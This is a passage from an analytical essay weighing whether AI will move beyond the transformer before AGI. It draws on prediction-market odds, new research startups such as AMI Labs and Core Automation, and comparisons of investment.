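With the deadline close, the proposition looks very likely to come true. No rival to the transformer has publicly taken the lead. Companies keep the designs of their best models secret, but "Transformer-like" is loose enough to cover most hybrids they might be using. Doubt about what the phrase covers may have kept Manifold's traders from being more confident, as one of them asked how hybrids such as Jamba would count.

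A win for the transformer would be weak evidence about whether training had gone through a paradigm shift. One trader sold a position against the transformer because they believed researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on better reinforcement learning. If that work led to a new learning principle inside a transformer, the proposition would hold even though the field had gone through a paradigm shift.

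A related Manifold market, *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, is more directly about AGI. It stood at 51 per cent on 1 February 2026 and at 44 per cent three weeks later. Its rules count a model as a transformer if it passes information between tokens mainly through attention, including linear attention. Hybrids with three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer would therefore qualify. Traders gave roughly even odds that the first AGI will use an architecture further from the transformer than today's hybrids are. But these odds are weak evidence, because the market uses play money, its price moved seven points in three weeks, and it may not resolve for decades.

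### Where the money goes

Several well-known researchers have left large companies to work on alternatives. The publication Transformer reports that most of the new companies are pursuing either world models, which predict the consequences of actions, or reinforcement learning without human-written training data. LeCun's AMI Labs aims to build world models that work beyond the physical domain, so that a system could plan the steps towards a goal such as entering a new market. Tworek and Anil founded Core Automation to build an architecture that learns during use. They are open to keeping the transformer, but Anil argues that it performs too few computation steps in sequence and considers written-out reasoning a slow and expensive workaround.

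Results so far are modest. V-JEPA 2 and BDH-CQ have managed only simple robot movements and visual puzzles. Sakana AI reports a way to train networks of up to 1,000 layers without backpropagation, using only adjustments that each part of the network can calculate locally. The company hopes this will eventually let developers spread training over many separate processors. None of this work has produced a general system that competes with the leading language models.

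Sums like Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion are small compared with what companies spend on scaling. Generative AI companies raised $56 billion in venture capital in 2024, according to Live Science, and Fortune puts spending on computing hardware and its energy supply at hundreds of billions. This difference could be read as a sign that investors think a new paradigm is unnecessary, or at least unlikely to come soon.

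But investors do not have to think an idea will probably work before they pay for it. Suppose that a company which found the route to AGI would be worth $1 trillion. Ignoring the long wait and the shares that later investors would take, $3 billion is a fair price if the chance of success is

$$\frac{3}{1{,}000} = 0.3\%$$

Investment in alternatives to scaling is hard to interpret, because somebody who is 99 per cent sure that scaling will suffice could still invest in them. Spending on scaling is equally hard to interpret, because data centres can earn a return from sales of today's language models even if those models never become AGI.

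The founders' choices are more informative than their investors'. Tworek left a senior position at the company that was furthest ahead in reasoning models, which suggests that he believes in his new approach. This evidence is one-sided, though, because researchers who are satisfied with scaling stay where they are and attract no attention. A new company also can't outspend OpenAI on larger transformers, so it needs a different idea whether or not the field needs one.

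Their need for capital also bears on proposition 2, because the discoverers of the next paradigm would not have to raise billions if it needed only a clever idea and a few graphics chips. Some of that money pays for salaries and later scaling, but Sutskever also wants big computers for his new age of research. The clearest financial sign of a coming shift would be a leading laboratory giving a large part of its training compute to something other than a transformer, because the laboratory would be giving up runs that it already knows how to turn into revenue.
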